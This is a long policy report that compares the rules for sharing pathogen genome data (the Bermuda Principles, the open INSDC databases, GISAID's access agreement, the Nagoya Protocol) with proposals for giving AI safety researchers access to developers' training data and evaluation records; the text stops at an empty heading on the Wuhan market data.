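# Pathogen Sequence Sharing as a Model for Giving Safety Researchers Access to AI Training and Evaluation Data

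## What is shared, who holds it and why they hesitate

Pathogen sequence sharing means passing the genetic code of a virus or bacterium, written out as text, from the laboratory that read it to other scientists and public health agencies. Over about thirty years, scientists and governments have built rules for who may see a sequence, how soon and on what conditions, and for what the country of origin gets in return. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now hold data that outsiders want for somewhat similar reasons. Safety researchers want to see the companies' test records and sometimes the material the models learned from. The rules for this access are new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who open non-public information to outsiders usually do so under one-off contracts, on terms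 the public rarely sees.

In both fields, whoever holds the data bears the risks of releasing it, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A laboratory that uploads a new flu sequence may lose the chance to publish on it first, and its country may lose a season of tourism, but the resulting vaccine protects people everywhere. An AI company that shares its test records risks leaks and bad press, while a better idea of what the model might do mostly benefits the people it affects. Unless those incentives change, holders will share less than everyone else would like.

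Three roles come up throughout this report. A contributor, such as a laboratory, a country or an AI developer, puts data into a sharing arrangement. A user gets access to the data. There is usually also a steward, which holds the shared data or decides who may see it. Stewards vary. WHO's *Attributes and principles of genomic data-sharing platforms supporting surveillance of pathogens* (2025) notes, for example, that sequence databases differ in what they accept, who can use them and how they check submissions.

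### From a swab to a sequence

*Challenges and Opportunities for Global Genomic Surveillance Strategies in the COVID-19 Era* (Ling-Hu, Rios-Guzman and colleagues, 2022) describes how samples of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, are collected and analysed. A hospital or testing centre stores a nose or throat swab, often left over from a diagnostic test, in a fluid that preserves the virus's genetic material. A laboratory then reads that material. Cheap tests can tell known variants apart, but only sequencing the whole genome can detect a mutation that nobody has seen before.

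A sequencing machine produces many overlapping fragments of the genome, called raw reads, which software assembles into a single best estimate, the consensus sequence. Most laboratories deposit the consensus sequence, but many do not deposit the raw reads. The consensus sequence is enough for routine surveillance, but *Future-proofing and maximizing the utility of metadata* points out that other scientists need the raw reads to compare methods, check that a result is reproducible, and spot rarer versions of the virus in the same sample.

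Metadata is the information about where a sequence came from. *CLIMB-COVID*, an account of the system that British laboratories used to pool their sequences, treats the time, place and circumstance of the sample as essential to making a genome useful. The British consortium required very few fields, to spare busy laboratories, and gave each field an access level of public, consortium or restricted. Elsewhere, metadata is often missing. Hospitals hold the clinical records, health departments hold the outbreak data, research centres hold the genomes, and frequently nobody links them. Countries that share sequences can also differ in how much metadata they attach. The United States and the United Kingdom uploaded the most SARS-CoV-2 sequences to GISAID, the largest database of virus sequences, but Ling-Hu and colleagues found the patient's age and sex attached to only about half of the American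 sequences and under 5% of the British ones.

Others can use shared sequences very quickly. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 sequences on 10 January 2020, and the first diagnostic test was available on 13 January, according to *Global genomic surveillance strategy for pathogens with pandemic and epidemic potential 2022-2032* (Carter, Yu and colleagues, 2022). The test took only three days because a genetic test just has to recognise a stretch of the virus's code, so its designers could work from the sequence without waiting for a physical sample. Vaccine designers can start from the sequence too. Later in an outbreak, scientists mainly use sequences to track the virus. Laboratories often upload them within 24 to 48 hours of collecting samples, according to Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database*, and tools such as Nextstrain use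 them to identify new variants more or less as they appear. *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* reports that GISAID held over 15.8 million SARS-CoV-2 sequences from 216 countries and territories by the end of June 2023.

### What pathogen contributors stand to lose

Individual scientists fear being scooped. *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017) draws on more than 20 interviews with people involved in sharing flu data. Several of them said that careers depend on publishing first, but that in an outbreak the laboratories closest to the patients have the most data and the least time to write, while a distant researcher with no patients can download the data and start work. Some scientists therefore withheld their sequences until their own papers were out. Researchers interviewed for *Data as scientific currency*, a study of data sharing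 in sub-Saharan Africa, described the same hoarding, driven by a fear that better-funded teams would take their ideas.

A related grievance is losing credit, which can happen even where nobody is racing. Scientists in poorer countries complained to flu researchers abroad that analyses of samples they had sent were presented at international meetings without notice, or published in papers without their names.

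The survey evidence on how widespread this is is thin and points in two directions. Shreedhar, Jaenisch and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying the motivators, benefits and barriers to sharing participant-level data and samples*, collected 78 responses in 2020 from teams studying diseases such as Zika and dengue. Lack of benefit-sharing was the most common bad experience, but only 18 people described a bad experience at all. Four of those had never heard what the recipients found, four had received no credit, and three complained that there was no plan for sharing benefits or collaborating. The survey also covered patient data and human samples, not virus sequences. By contrast, van Geest, Thomas-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Community needs for FAIR pathogen data*, surveyed 136 people who work with pathogen data, and 62% said that inadequate recognition was not a significant barrier. They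 complained about money (74%), the difficulty of combining data from separate systems (68%) and a shortage of skilled staff (52%). However, more than half of them worked in the United States, and the question was about working with data, which is closer to a user's problem than a contributor's. The most likely explanation is that fear of losing credit most affects scientists outside well-funded laboratories. A scheme that fixes credit but ignores staff and money would still leave a lot of data unshared.

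Governments worry instead that they will be punished for sharing. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the 2003 SARS outbreak, and cites one estimate that the outbreak cost the world economy 40 billion dollars. The disease would have caused some of that loss even if no one had reported it. The Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 is a clearer example, because South Africa did what the world had asked. In November 2021 it announced the variant within days of finding it, which helped WHO and other countries prepare. Many rich countries promptly banned travel to southern Africa. In *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries*, the country's foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing", and noted that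 countries which found the variant in people with no recent link to the region were treated very differently. According to *The End of the Beginning?*, patients in southern Africa were then often the last to get the vaccines updated for Omicron.

That last complaint, about watching others profit, predates COVID-19. During the H5N1 bird flu scare of the mid-2000s, companies developed vaccines from samples that southeast Asian countries had sent abroad. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett recount that nobody had consulted those countries about passing the samples to industry, and that many of them could not afford the vaccines. Indonesia, which then had the most human cases, stopped sharing its samples in December 2006. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* describes a bloc of about a hundred developing countries that now wants guaranteed access to vaccines, treatments and tests as a condition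 of sharing pathogen data rapidly.

### What AI developers hold

An AI model learns from training data, first a very large amount of text and other material, and then a smaller set of examples and feedback that shapes how it behaves. After training, developers and outside testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work, and each test produces records.

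| Data | What it consists of | Why a safety researcher wants it | What release could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answers | The tasks the model faces and the answers that count as correct | To judge whether the test measures what it should | Contamination; hazardous content |
| Outputs and transcripts | The model's replies and, where it uses tools, a log of its actions | To check the scoring and find behaviour that an average hides | A recipe for repeating a successful attack |
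| Reasoning text | The working a model writes before it answers | To look for clues to why it acted as it did | Rivals can train their own models on it |
| Scores and supporting records | Results, margins of error, model version, settings, scoring rules | To repeat the test or compare models | Mostly embarrassment |
| Training data | Source material, plus later examples and feedback | To trace a behaviour to its origin or check for contamination | Lawsuits, loss of privacy, loss of trade secrets |
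| Usage records | Conversations with real users | To see what goes wrong outside the laboratory | Users' privacy |

An outsider can learn little from scores alone, even though they look like the easy item on that list. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its plausible range on a new set of similar questions is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87 may be no better. The outsider also needs to know which version of the model was tested, what instructions it received and, if a second AI model graded the answers, what instructions that model received.

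Another reason to want the records is that the company has an interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Even if companies act in complete good faith, there is a case for having more people check the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that the science of testing models is immature and that developers sometimes rush their pre-release tests.

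The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly provides for this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must give qualified outside evaluators, where needed, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as well as the model's written reasoning and internal signals such as activations (the numbers inside the network as it computes). Activations come from access to the model itself, but the other items are mostly records, which resemble sequence files.

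Developers hold nearly all of this, although outside testers and government institutes own some of the test sets. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The leading ones gave researchers no access to training data, and none shared information about usage trends. The developers also ran the access programmes themselves, which made them both contributor and steward in the terms used above. This let them favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less.

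### Why developers hold back

Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers withheld training data because of legal and reputational risk as well as competition. A rival could use a list of sources to build the same model, and a copyright holder could use it to work out whom to sue. Sharing users' conversations raises a separate problem, since people tell chatbots private things and never agreed to let researchers read them.

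Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, but they point out that companies routinely show sensitive information, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. That seems right, so commercial secrecy is a good reason to set conditions on access but a poor reason to refuse it, and embarrassment is a weak reason to do either.

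Concerns about hazardous content are harder to dismiss. To find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a tester may need questions and correct answers about building one. Records of how testers got past a model's safeguards also show others how to do it. The Canadian guidance suggests publishing how the test-makers built and checked such a dataset, perhaps with some invented examples, and sharing the contents only with vetted recipients who need them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that fuller disclosure makes results more credible and helps other researchers repeat and compare studies, but describes the trade-offs as complex.

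Contamination is a problem specific to AI testing. If a tester publishes exam questions, developers may collect them with the other internet text they use to train the next model. That model then scores well because it was trained on the questions, and its score no longer predicts how it will do on anything new. Test-makers can add a "canary string", an unusual run of characters that helps developers find and remove the file, but it doesn't help once somebody copies the questions without the string. A more reliable defence is to keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the private and published sets. A model that does much better on the published questions has probably been trained on them. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the Canadian guidance concludes that only withholding a large share of the test reduces the risk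 substantially. This is the only fear on the list that outside testers fully share, because a leaked test loses its value for everyone who relied on it.

### Three sets of rules under one name

Calling any orderly scheme for sharing sensitive data "Nagoya-style", after the best-known treaty in the area, conflates three sets of rules that developed separately and have different aims.

The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 is about consent and benefit-sharing. According to *Sharing Pathogen Sequence Data for Global Scientific Research under the Nagoya Protocol*, users of plant, animal or microbial genetic resources must follow national rules that require the provider's prior informed consent and mutually agreed terms, including terms for sharing the benefits.

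Rapid release with credit comes from the genome projects and from GISAID, whose users must identify themselves and promise to acknowledge contributors. GISAID's *Enabling rapid and open access to epidemic and pandemic virus data* describes its purpose as removing what discourages scientists from sharing before they publish. This arrangement gets scientists acknowledged in papers, but it does not get their countries vaccines.

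Biosecurity policy limits sharing to prevent misuse, largely regardless of the contributor's wishes. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes risk tiers for the narrow subset of new biological data that could give AI models dangerous abilities. It cites evidence from ESM3, a protein-generating model that was noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when viral proteins were left out of its training data. Under rules of this kind, a laboratory willing to share its data without credit or payment might still have to restrict access to it.

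The three can conflict over a single file. If a laboratory sequences an alarming new virus on Monday, rapid release would put the sequence online by Wednesday, consent may require a negotiation before anyone outside the country uses it, and limits on misuse may keep part of the data from most people permanently. Anyone who proposes to borrow "the pathogen model" for AI has to say which of these they mean.

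Searches turned up no published work that applies these rules to safety researchers' access to AI data, so the comparison is this reference's own. The closest works address other questions. Thomas's *Large Looting Models* applies Nagoya's principles to AI companies that train models on genetic sequences without the consent of the communities the samples came from. In that case the company is the user and owes something in return, whereas here it is the contributor, and safety researchers want access to its data. *Our Digital Data Should Be Treated as a National Asset*, an opinion piece from the consultancy Moores Rowland, likens Indonesia's bird flu samples to the data its citizens generate online. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* uses "benefit sharing" to mean spreading the economic and social gains from AI to more countries, which has little to do with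 researchers' access to test transcripts.

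## The Human Genome Project's release rules and the open sequence databases

The rules for rapid release began with human DNA rather than pathogens. The Human Genome Project, a public effort by laboratories in six countries, produced the first reference copy of the human genome between 1990 and 2003. When the project began, geneticists normally released a sequence when the paper about it was published, and sometimes a year later. In 1992 the project's American funders gave their laboratories six months to deposit data after producing it. In 1996 the project's leaders shortened the deadline to about a day.

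### Daily release, agreed in Bermuda

About 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda in February 1996, sponsored mainly by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea of daily release to two of them, John Sulston of the Sanger Centre near Cambridge and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis. Both had spent years on the genome of a nematode worm, in a small field where laboratories shared unfinished data to avoid repeating work and help catch each other's mistakes. Sulston wrote the terms on a whiteboard. Large centres would automatically post any assembled stretch of human sequence longer than 1,000 letters on their own websites, preferably daily, and would send finished sequence to the public databases immediately.

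The centres posted raw sequence every night partly for coordination and partly to block patents on genes whose function nobody yet knew, since a patent office will not grant a patent on something already public. Nightly posting also kept the biggest centres from working on the sequence in private before smaller ones could see it.

Many people disliked the plan. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the meeting and later said that a laboratory needs more than 24 hours to tell whether its machine is running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a large private non-profit laboratory, did not object to centres choosing nightly release, but thought it wrong to force the practice on everyone. Sulston answered that the nightly data were only a "prerelease", which the centres would label as unfinished and people could ignore. His answer seems fair if users check whether the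 data are labelled as unfinished.

### What made laboratories comply

The Bermuda Principles had no legal force. The delegates voted as individuals, by a show of hands. Francis Collins, who ran the genome centre at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), later recalled that most people in the room had no authority to decide anything. The official reports called the vote unanimous, but Olson doubts there was even a majority.

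The principles had force because NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for about 90% of the project's human sequencing, both made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. NIH's version was weaker than the wording on the whiteboard, asking for release "as rapidly as possible". NIH also could not forbid patents, because American law lets grant recipients patent inventions made with public money, so it discouraged them and promised to watch for them.

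Countries that paid for their own sequencing were harder to persuade to follow the release rules. The German research ministry let its scientists keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a consortium of eight companies access three months before the public. In March 1997 Collins and his counterpart at the US Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that Germany would not really be taking part in the project if this continued. The ministry dropped the arrangement for its sequencing laboratories by early 1998, and said years later that it could not trace any patents to the arrangement. Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and let its lead laboratory comply under an unwritten understanding. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

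The project also tied data release to how much of the genome a centre could reserve for sequencing, which gave laboratories a reason to publish. From 1997, a centre could reserve only about three times as much as it had released the year before, so one that withheld its data would lose stretches of the genome to its rivals.

Even so, many laboratories missed the 24-hour target. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that the Sanger Centre was posting data weekly a month before the Bermuda meeting. In 1997 some centres released data only once a quarter, and Japanese rules allowed finished sequence to wait up to nine months, reduced to six in 1998. The bigger change was that laboratories now released data before publishing papers on them. Venter's company Celera set out in 1998 to sequence the genome privately and sell access. It promised quarterly releases but never made them, and no public funder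 had the leverage to make it do so.

The best measurement of what openness achieved comes from the economist Heidi Williams, who compared genes that the public project sequenced first with genes that spent time behind Celera's licence terms. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the openly released genes drew 20–30% more scientific citations, with a similar gain in diagnostic tests. This is good evidence that open data lead to more research and diagnostic tests than data behind a paywall. It does not show that daily release works better than quarterly release, and it measures research on the genes, not credit for the people who sequenced them.

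### Protecting the first paper

A centre that posted its data overnight risked having someone else publish the first analysis. In January 2003 the Wellcome Trust brought about 40 people to Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to address this problem. The resulting report, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (Wellcome Trust, 2003), covers "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to produce data for other scientists. A workshop in Toronto in May 2009 extended rapid release to more kinds of large data set and made the protections for data producers more specific. It did not extend rapid release to ordinary hypothesis-testing studies, so researchers could still hold back data from those until they published.

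| | Fort Lauderdale, 2003 | Toronto, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Make free, unrestricted release a condition of the grant; pay for databases and for the producers' own first analyses | State the release rules when inviting applications; send data-sharing plans to peer review; give credit for early release |
| Data producers | Release at once without restrictions; publish a project description that others can cite | Publish a citable statement of the planned analyses; reserve only analyses of the whole data set, ideally for a year at most |
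| Data users | Cite the source; respect the producer's interest in publishing first | Publish non-overlapping work at any time, with citation; talk to the producer about work that overlaps |

The scheme relies on the published plan. Other scientists can see in advance which analyses the producer wants to do, so they can avoid those or propose publishing together, and a journal's reviewers can check whether they did. But neither meeting gave the producer an enforceable right to publish first. The Fort Lauderdale group considered one and concluded that guaranteeing it would require restrictions that would defeat the purpose of open release. They asked producers to accept the occasional breach of etiquette as "a necessary risk".

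It is hard to say how often that risk came true. Participants at the Toronto workshop reported that papers by outsiders had rarely affected the producers' own later publications, but they were drawing on experience rather than a count. *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data* (2019) raises a complaint from the users' side, that producers were still attaching conditions to data already officially public. It adds that the guidelines recognise the conflict between free use and first publication but do not resolve it.

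### Databases without a gatekeeper

Most of these sequences, and many pathogen sequences, end up in the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC). Three public institutions run it: the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) at NIH, which hosts GenBank; the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge; and Japan's National Institute of Genetics. They exchange records daily, so a scientist can deposit a sequence with one and find it through the others.

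*Nucleotide Sequence Database Policies* (Brunak, Danchin and colleagues, 2002) commits the open sequence databases to giving free access to every record, with no licence, no fee and no ban on any type of publication. Each record stays permanently accessible under its own accession number. Users give credit by citing the original submission, as they would cite a paper, and the policy contains no penalty for those who don't.

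Users can also stay anonymous. NCBI's *GenBank Overview* points them to a download server that requires no account. It warns that some submitters may claim patents or copyright in their sequences, and that NCBI cannot judge those claims. "No restrictions" therefore means the steward adds none of its own. Because the steward does not know who its users are, it cannot tell a contributor who downloaded a sequence or pursue anyone who used it without credit. The INSDC refuses genomic data that need controlled access, so anyone who wants to restrict some pathogen sequences would have to store them elsewhere.

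In return, scientists can build on the records without negotiating. Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, describe a free tool that pulls filtered sets of viral sequences from NCBI, which holds over 9 million records for SARS-CoV-2 and over 1.5 million for influenza A. They also found that an archive becomes untidy when submitters fill in the forms themselves. For example, three flu sequences from Korea have a blank location field and "Asia" as the region, and the country appears only in the virus's name.

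### The first coronavirus genome

In the first days of January 2020, several Chinese laboratories had the genome of the new coronavirus but were under orders not to publish it. The Standard's *Virus genome wrapped in secrecy* describes a confidential notice in which China's National Health Commission barred laboratories from publishing about the virus without permission. Commission officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the pathogen and to have four state laboratories identify it at the same time so that the results would be consistent.

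Three government laboratories had the sequence by 3 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced 'Considerable Frustration' With China's Delays*, which summarises an Associated Press investigation. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had it by 5 January, and Zhang warned the commission that the virus was "likely infectious". His group then released its sequence without the authorities, on a virology website on 10 or 11 January, depending on the time zone, though GISAID also claims the first release. Government officials released the genome only after that, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, which attributes the delay largely to information controls and competition within the Chinese health system. WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately".

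The delay was therefore a little over a week. The first diagnostic test came about three days after the release, so laboratories could probably have had one a week earlier. The Daily Beast's *China Held Back One Key Bit of Information for Fighting COVID-19* repeats a figure of 100- to 200-fold growth in the outbreak between 2 and 30 January, but that period is almost three weeks longer than the delay, and much of the growth would have happened anyway.

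The virologist Lili Ren had already uploaded a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a US database, on 28 December 2019, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*. Three days later GenBank emailed Ren to ask for missing annotations, the Sun Journal reports. Ren did not supply them, and GenBank deleted the submission from its queue on 16 January, four days after it published a nearly identical sequence from another team. NIH told the committee that the entry "lacked the necessary information required for publication", according to VOA.

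Jesse Bloom, a virus expert in Seattle, told The San Juan Daily Star that the sequence would have strongly suggested to anyone who looked at it in December that a new coronavirus was causing the pneumonia in Wuhan. The committee's Republican leaders took the episode as a reason to distrust Beijing, but for those two weeks the sequence was in an American government queue, waiting for paperwork. GenBank's checks were meant to keep the archive in order, and apparently nothing in them would flag an unknown virus among the other incomplete entries.

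### The case against open release

Open release takes away a laboratory's head start. This was a large part of its appeal in Bermuda, because the laboratories with a head start were the best-equipped sequencing centres in the world. In an outbreak, the laboratories nearest the patients have the head start. They already fear that others will publish before them, and those in poorer countries often lack the computers to analyse their data quickly.

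In January 2021, more than 500 scientists signed an open letter asking colleagues to put their coronavirus sequences in the INSDC databases. *Scientists call for fully open sharing of coronavirus genome data* (Van Noorden, 2021) quotes Senjuti Saha, a microbiologist in Dhaka, who had seen academics in wealthier countries take such data out of context without consulting or crediting the people who produced them. Saha called this "heart-breaking and demotivating" and worried that a push for full openness would lead laboratories in poorer countries to hold their sequences back until they had analysed them.

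The signatories replied mainly that GISAID's data were harder to check and reuse. GISAID's users may not republish its sequences without the provider's permission. A team that builds a family tree of variants from GISAID data therefore cannot publish the full data set alongside it, and readers who want to test the tree have to collect the data from GISAID again. Guy Cochrane, who headed the European archive, added that GISAID's contributors post assembled genomes without the raw reads. Assembly involves guesswork about machine errors, which can look exactly like mutations. The INSDC databases accept raw reads as well as assembled genomes.

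Cochrane is right about checking, but better checking would not have led data users to cite Saha's colleagues. On citation, Cochrane said only that the European institute was looking for ways to share benefits while keeping data open. Neither side in Van Noorden's account gave figures on how often users of open data fail to credit the contributor.

At the time of the letter, GISAID had more than 450,000 coronavirus genomes, while the European portal for open data had 55,000 assembled genomes and 270,000 sets of raw reads. Many laboratories evidently preferred a database with conditions, although Rolf Apweiler, the European institute's co-director, suspected that some of them wrongly believed GISAID passed their data on to the open databases. The gap appears to have narrowed a good deal since then. NCBI had 9 million records in 2026, and GISAID held 15.8 million sequences in mid-2023.

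### Who pays for the databases

These databases charge nobody and depend on a handful of public funders. *A decentralized future for the open-science databases* (Sharma, Munteanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves them exposed to budget cuts and changes of government, and cites reports that US federal agencies had removed or altered scientific content on their websites under political pressure. GenBank belongs to one of those agencies. The European institute is safer because it is part of an intergovernmental organisation supported by many member states.

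Open sequence databases cost little relative to their benefits. UniProt, a protein database outside the INSDC, costs about €14.6 million a year and, by one estimate that Sharma and colleagues cite, produces benefits worth €373 million to €565 million. The difficulty is that scientists all over the world benefit, but most of their governments pay nothing towards the database.

The daily exchange between the three INSDC partners offers some protection against data loss, but less than it appears to. Sharma and colleagues warn that the partners fully synchronise only a fraction of their data and share only part of the American archive of raw reads. If the US government stopped funding its databases, the assembled genomes would probably survive in Europe and Japan, but some of the raw reads that Cochrane wanted for checking them might not. Sharma and colleagues would prefer a network of databases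 run by institutions in many countries to common standards. They concede that having separate repositories worked badly in the past because the systems could not work together.

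## GISAID: access for registered users on conditions

GISAID sets conditions that the open databases do not, but its founders were reacting against a database that was far more restrictive.

### A closed database for bird flu

From about 1997, Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a flu sequence database funded by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When H5N1 bird flu began to spread between countries in 2004, several affected governments did not want WHO to share their sequences without permission. Los Alamos responded by putting the H5 sequences behind a password, which it gave only to scientists who were sequencing such viruses themselves. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett found that people without access saw this as a closed club. Some complained that they could not tell how their own viruses were related to those circulating elsewhere.

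In February 2006 Ilaria Capua, an Italian veterinary scientist, received a bird flu sample from Nigeria, the first from Africa. Los Alamos offered her the password to a restricted database in return for the sequence. She refused, put the sequence in GenBank where anyone could read it, and urged other laboratories to do the same. At the time, according to *From Open Access to Circular Health*, leading laboratories kept such sequences in databases that very few people could enter.

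The bad press drew in Peter Bogner, a studio executive with no background in flu or public health. The UN Secretary-General's office asked him to look into reports that WHO was running a secret database, and he soon met with flu scientists and the Indonesian health minister. In August 2006 *Nature* published a letter from Bogner, Capua and more than 70 scientists proposing a consortium. Members would share sequences with one another, analyse them together, and put them in the open databases within six months.

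GISAID opened in May 2008 without the last part of that plan. Bogner and several flu scientists had come to think that disputes over fairness would continue if the data ended up in archives with anonymous users. They instead spent 18 months on an access agreement, and GISAID's *Database Access Agreement* describes consultations with governments, flu researchers and companies during that process. Bogner brought in lawyers who had worked with him on broadcasting rights, and the agreement resembles a media licence in that the owner keeps the rights and the licensee may use the material but not pass it on. He also paid most of GISAID's setup cost, a sum in the low to middle seven figures.

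GISAID soon fell into a legal dispute over the contract for its first database, which was in Switzerland. In 2009 it opened a new database in Germany, hosted by the German government. Contributors still owned their sequences, so GISAID could move the data once they agreed.

### What users agree to

The version of the access agreement in GISAID (2011) is a licence between GISAID and one person. Anyone can register, scientist or not. GISAID checks each applicant's identity once and issues a personal login, so it knows who has seen the data and whom to hold to the terms. It does not license laboratories or universities, which later caused trouble for people who work in teams.

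Users who publish must credit both the laboratory that first obtained the specimen and the one that submitted the sequence, which are often in different countries. The rule is meant to keep the hospital that took the swab from being overlooked in favor of the better-equipped laboratory that sequenced it.

Users must also "make best efforts to collaborate with representatives of the Originating Laboratory" and involve them in further research. The agreement does not define best efforts, so a user cannot tell whether one email is enough, what to do if the laboratory refuses, or whether to hold back a finished paper until the laboratory has published its own.

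The rule against resharing is much stricter. Users may not share the data with anyone who has not registered, or use it in connection with another flu sequence database or a separate website, unless GISAID authorises it.

Contributors also accept limits. They cannot delay release, because GISAID makes sequences available as soon as its curators have checked them and does not store restricted ones. They keep any ownership rights they had, but they must let other registered users develop vaccines and tests from the data, and nobody owes them money or doses in return. The terms include no benefit-sharing, unless possible co-authorship for collaborators counts.

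A user's rights end automatically on any breach, without written notice. GISAID can suspend access to some or all of the data without warning, and can end the agreement "for any or no reason" on 30 days' notice. A user who objects can go to arbitration in Germany under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, but that is of little use to a scientist who needs this week's sequences. The agreement offers no quicker or cheaper process, and it does not say who decides whether a breach has occurred.

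For years this mattered little, because GISAID rarely used these powers. Elbe and Buckland-Merrett report that by January 2016 it had revoked the access of about 0.16% of active users, which would be around ten people. Bogner settled the awkward cases himself. In April 2013, Masato Tashiro, who directed a WHO flu centre in Tokyo, was about to publish an analysis of H7N9, a new bird flu, using Chinese sequences from GISAID. The Chinese scientists' own paper was due a day later. Tashiro said he had offered them co-authorship and they had declined. Bogner intervened, and Tashiro's paper came out a day late, after theirs. Everyone accepted the outcome, but it depended on Bogner's contacts and did not settle whether the agreement had required Tashiro to wait.

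### How much GISAID holds, and why

GISAID's *The average Nation shares 90% of its SARS-CoV-2 genetic sequence data exclusively* (2026) reports 17.6 million SARS-CoV-2 sequences from 222 countries and territories by 31 January 2026. About half came from the United States (5.4 million) and the United Kingdom (3.5 million). In November 2026 GISAID's home page listed 22.7 million submissions across all its databases, which now also cover flu, mpox, RSV (a common respiratory virus) and insect- and tick-borne viruses. All these figures are GISAID's own counts.

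The 90% in that title is an average of national percentages, so Jersey, with one sequence, counts as much as the United States. The share of all sequences that exist only in GISAID is probably much lower, since NCBI's open collection is more than half the size of GISAID's.

GISAID treats the 90% figure as a sign of contributors' confidence. The figure is poor evidence for the stronger claim by GISAID's supporters that its terms persuaded reluctant countries to share, because GISAID's *27 EU Countries SARS CoV 2 data sharing* (2025) gives the same percentage for the average EU member state. Denmark and Germany were not withholding sequences for fear of missing out on vaccines. Their laboratories may have used GISAID because everyone else did, or because their flu teams already had accounts.

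Flu provides better evidence. Indonesia, which had stopped sharing its virus samples in 2006, resumed sharing H5N1 data through GISAID in 2008. China posted the genomes from the first three human cases of H7N9 on 31 March 2013, the day it reported the outbreak to WHO. As of October 2016, laboratories had directly submitted about 40% of the flu viruses in GISAID's database, and the rest had been copied from the open archives. Among viruses collected in the previous six months, the direct share was 93%. Laboratories with new data, which have the most to lose from being scooped, evidently preferred GISAID, although some of these submissions were routine uploads by the WHO centres that choose strains for the seasonal vaccine.

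Bogner's diplomacy may have done as much as the contract to persuade countries to share sequences. In the summer of 2006, before there was any agreement, he persuaded Indonesia's health minister to release the sequences from a worrying cluster of cases in Sumatra. They went into GenBank, the kind of archive that GISAID was supposed to improve on. The contract's promise of credit also didn't help Chinese laboratories in January 2020, when their government had forbidden them to publish the coronavirus genome.

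The terms probably made it easier for a few governments, above all Indonesia and China, to share flu data that they might otherwise have withheld. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* argues that unrestricted release helps public health only if the people who produce the data are comfortable uploading it. Nobody has shown a larger effect, and doing so would be difficult because, as Elbe and Buckland-Merrett's interviewees pointed out, no one knows how many viruses laboratories sequence and never share.

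### Complaints in 2021

The open letter of January 2021 was an argument about principle. Two months later, *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* (Wadman, 2021) reported complaints about how GISAID was running its database.

Angie Hinrichs, a software developer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, maintains a website that shows what is known about each position in the virus's genome. In December 2020 she asked GISAID for a data feed, which would deliver new sequences automatically. She did not get one, and she lost access to two ready-made files she had been using. She emailed repeatedly to ask for them back. Meanwhile she had to download sequences 10,000 at a time and open each record separately to see most of its metadata, and her family trees of the virus fell behind.

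A dozen scientists told Wadman similar stories of unexplained interruptions, angry phone calls and threatening legal letters. They are a small fraction of GISAID's thousands of users, but many refused to be named for fear of losing access, so others probably kept quiet altogether. One described "being terrified that if I take a step wrong I will lose access". When users cannot interpret a rule and can be penalized without notice, they become cautious well beyond what the rule forbids. Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* (2021), the printed version of the report, adds that many of the critics blamed Bogner for a secretive and controlling culture.

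The ban on resharing also made small technical problems persist. *Efficient compression of SARS-CoV-2 genome data using Nucleotide Archival Format* found that GISAID compressed its bulk files inefficiently, and that outsiders could not offer a better version because they may not redistribute the data. Among the open databases, the European and Japanese archives failed to deliver their full collections in one download and GenBank took more than 30 hours, but anyone could legally repackage the files and put them online.

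### The Wuhan market data

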